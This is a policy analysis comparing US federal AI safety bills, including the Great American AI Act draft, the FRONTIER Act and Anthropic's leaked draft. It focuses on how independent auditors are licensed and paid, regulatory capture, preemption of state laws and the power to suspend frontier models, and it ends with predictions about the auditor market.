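### Auditors in three proposals

The bills in Congress rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that would examine a developer's confidential records and judge whether its safety measures are adequate. Virginia has told officials to study the idea, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

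The table compares the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July and a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that *Politico* published in October. The first proposal relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
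|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits auditors | CAISI's director licenses them | A Commerce under secretary licenses IVOs, but not the auditors who do yearly compliance audits | Auditors certify themselves and register with Commerce |
| Who picks and pays them | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written | The developer. Pay for compliance audits can't depend on the result, and rules for IVOs are still to be written | The developer, but pay can't depend on the result |
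| Who sees reports | CAISI and state attorneys general who opt in. Freedom-of-information requests don't apply | The under secretary gets IVO reports, and the public gets redacted compliance audits | Commerce must hear of an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Who can halt a model | A court, if an attorney general asks it to enforce the act | The secretary of commerce, for 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time | A federal court, if Commerce proves its case |
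| State laws preempted | Those that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, permanently | Much the same, plus state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Both congressional proposals would require an auditor seeking a licence to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to submit its planned tests and methods for approval. The auditor's main task would be to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves the auditor a great deal of discretion, because there is no agreed way to weigh a benefit such as faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic.

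The FRONTIER Act also leaves this judgement to the developer first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a company with a strong incentive to release a model shouldn't decide whether the model's benefits justify the danger. An IVO could disagree and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, but the model might already be in use.

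The secretary could then suspend the model before a full hearing. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it, and Congress would receive a copy. A developer that ignored the order could owe $10 million a day. The act would also make this the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent a repeat of June's surprise controls, unless officials gave a different reason.

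### Changes between the June draft and the July bill

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, said Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The draft would have overridden every state law aimed at AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Writers could use such summaries to find out whether a company had copied their books. The July bill overrides only rules about catastrophic risk, so it appears to leave the California law in place.

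Other changes also made the bill stricter. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI developers, called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

But some protections became weaker. A developer with $1 billion in yearly revenue would have needed an IVO under the June draft but not under the July bill, though it might still need a yearly compliance audit. The July bill also dropped the three-year limit on preemption. The June draft protected employees who reported violations and banned contracts that waived this protection, which is the usual remedy for rights transfer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the July bill does neither. Employees could report a danger to the under secretary but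 might lose their jobs for it.

The public record doesn't show who asked for each change. Independent groups got part of what they wanted on preemption, which is evidence against simple capture. The higher threshold for IVOs would suit medium-sized developers, and the loss of employee protections would suit developers of every size. But lawmakers may have had other reasons, such as leaving employee protections to a separate bill.

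### Anthropic's draft and its defence

Anthropic's draft AI bill would let anyone register as an auditor, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for auditors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes this warning and calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

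Bullock's prediction is plausible, and it applies to officially certified auditors as well as those who certify themselves. Gujarat's pollution auditors held official certificates and were still lenient with the plants that hired them. A licence can exclude the worst auditors, but the rest will still compete for clients who may prefer a report that finds few problems.

The draft also makes it difficult to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge, who would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the auditor's. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim does prefer the draft's terms on company security and on AI systems that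 do AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act, though.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft. Cimino said the draft translated ideas that Anthropic had already published and left out some things the company wanted, such as Amodei's recent proposals on the pace of AI development, which were too new. He said the thresholds for catastrophic harm came from California law. He also argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, but that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody could ever use the power.

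Cimino compared the process to emergency action on dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those laws deal with ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He added that in workplace cases a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the company. This is a good answer, because a judge could protect the public by ordering a brief suspension at once, and protect the developer by holding a full hearing afterwards.

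Anthropic promised to revise some of the draft and called its preemption wording "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for auditors and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its own model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm. He offered only further discussion on blocking models.

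Anthropic's earlier position makes the draft harder to defend. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The draft would have preempted state laws while setting no standards for auditors. But Anthropic also had an unusual reason to fear government power, because Commerce had forced its two best models offline four months earlier. Either worry about retaliation or a wish to escape regulation might well lead a company to write such a clause.

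Nobody has enacted the draft, so it is at most an attempt at capture. If it was one, the leak and the criticism that followed seem to have hindered it.

### OpenAI's blueprint and an industry regulator

OpenAI published its own plan in June, the same week as the draft Great American AI Act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as "reverse federalism". Under the plan, Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, then preempt the states. Congress would also strengthen CAISI.

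This would protect people in the other 47 states, and it would add little to OpenAI's obligations, because the company must obey the three state laws anyway. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might want a law requiring what it already does, and this resembles such a law. CSIS found that modest state bills close to industry practice had become law while the strictest ones had stalled.

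The timing of preemption can affect whether federal law requires audits. California dropped the independent audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025, and Illinois then passed a law that includes one. If Congress had preempted the states between the two laws, it might have copied a law without audits.

Some proposals would instead create an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. Most brokers must join to do business with the public, so membership works much like a licence. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

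An AI version of FINRA could hire experts at industry salaries and change its rules quickly. But FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, and few of them could threaten its budget by leaving. If six AI developers funded a similar body equally, each would supply a sixth of its income. Six companies could also agree much more easily than 3,000 on rules that suited them all, and Olson's argument suggests that they would. The government could reduce the danger by making membership compulsory, setting the fees and appointing most of the board, but that would make the body close to an ordinary agency.

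### Federal rules as a minimum

In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders, asking that the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter.

Two months later, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a bill along these lines, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would give the government emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said it would leave room for Utah's own safeguards. According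 to Targeted News Service, Trahan released an updated summary of the FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow.

A federal minimum that states can exceed makes capture less rewarding. A company that persuaded Congress to weaken the rules would still face stricter state rules, and capturing one state would remove only that state's extra rules. The drawback is that developers may have to follow several sets of rules, so states would need to keep their own exemptions for small developers.

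### What earlier audits and licences suggest

In Gujarat, researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and re-checked their work. This arrangement probably helped most there, but none of the three proposals in the table includes it. Bans on paying by result don't solve the problem, because an auditor who gets the same fee whatever it reports can still expect to lose the client next year if the report is harsh.

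Congress could have the government collect the fees and assign the auditors. Developers would object that an auditor might carry one company's secrets to another. This concern is serious because a single training method can be worth a great deal, but confidentiality rules and waiting periods between clients would reduce it. A smaller change would let the developer choose its first auditor and the government choose the next.

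The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI order another audit to reproduce an earlier result. But the developer would obtain that audit too, and the clause does not prevent it from hiring the same firm. Re-checks by CAISI's own staff would be more convincing. They should be feasible for tests of what a model can do, which others can repeat on the same model. They would be much less useful for judging whether a company could prevent a rare disaster.

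Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had already identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives auditors a good reason to record their doubts, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable one. Rating agencies seem to have become too pessimistic in this way after Dodd-Frank penalised only overly optimistic ratings. The under secretary could compare auditors' warnings with the results of later re-checks and penalise auditors for warning too much as well as too little.

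Lawsuits wouldn't discipline auditors under the June draft. The draft would protect a licensed IVO from claims over a catastrophe unless an injured person, or a dead person's representative, could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This might attract auditors that couldn't otherwise buy insurance, but it would take a remedy away from the public. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such immunity.

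The evidence on occupational licences is more encouraging for these bills. Midwife licensing saved lives when it tested for a skill that patients couldn't judge, and an IVO licence would do something similar. Any qualified firm could apply, and officials wouldn't decide whether the market needed another auditor. The weak point is the supply of applicants, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. A strict test of independence might exclude much of the expertise, while a loose one might admit auditors who are too close to those companies.

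### Predictions

If Congress passes one of these bills, researchers could check within a few years whether the auditors protect the public or mainly serve the developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the IVO market and its independence.

**Number of auditors.** Licensing will probably produce only a handful of IVOs at first, because few firms have the expertise and few developers need an IVO. Self-certification should produce more auditors and lower fees. Having more auditors gives developers more choice of lenient firms, but having very few would also be a problem. If one IVO checked every large developer, the government could hardly revoke its licence without leaving them all unaudited. The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire an IVO begins only after an IVO with room for a client gets a licence, so the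 duty would never start if none qualified.

If six companies need an IVO and three IVOs share the work equally, each IVO has two clients, and losing either would halve its income from this work. An IVO with no other business would need at least eleven equal clients to meet the SEC's limit for rating agencies, but this market has only six. Large accounting firms have other income, but some of it may come from selling other services to the same AI companies. If dependence makes auditors lenient, those with the most to lose from one client should report the fewest problems at that client.

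**Adverse findings.** An IVO would report at least twice a year, so six developers would produce at least twelve reports. If a quarter of such reports ought to record a serious weakness, there is only about a 3% chance that honest auditors would find none in all twelve. The real chance would be higher because reports on the same company will often agree. Since nobody knows the true rate of weaknesses either, a better test is to compare the auditors' findings with independent re-checks, as was done in Gujarat. It would also be a bad sign if developers often changed auditors after a critical report.

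Registration under the FRONTIER Act should have almost no effect on how many new companies begin training frontier models. If entry fell sharply below earlier trends while investment and chip supplies did not, the burden would be larger than the bill's text suggests. Informal White House approval is more likely to discourage newcomers, and waiting times would be the easiest evidence to collect. OpenAI waited twelve days between its limited release and the reported approval. If unfamiliar companies with comparable models regularly waited months, familiarity with officials would have become a competitive advantage.
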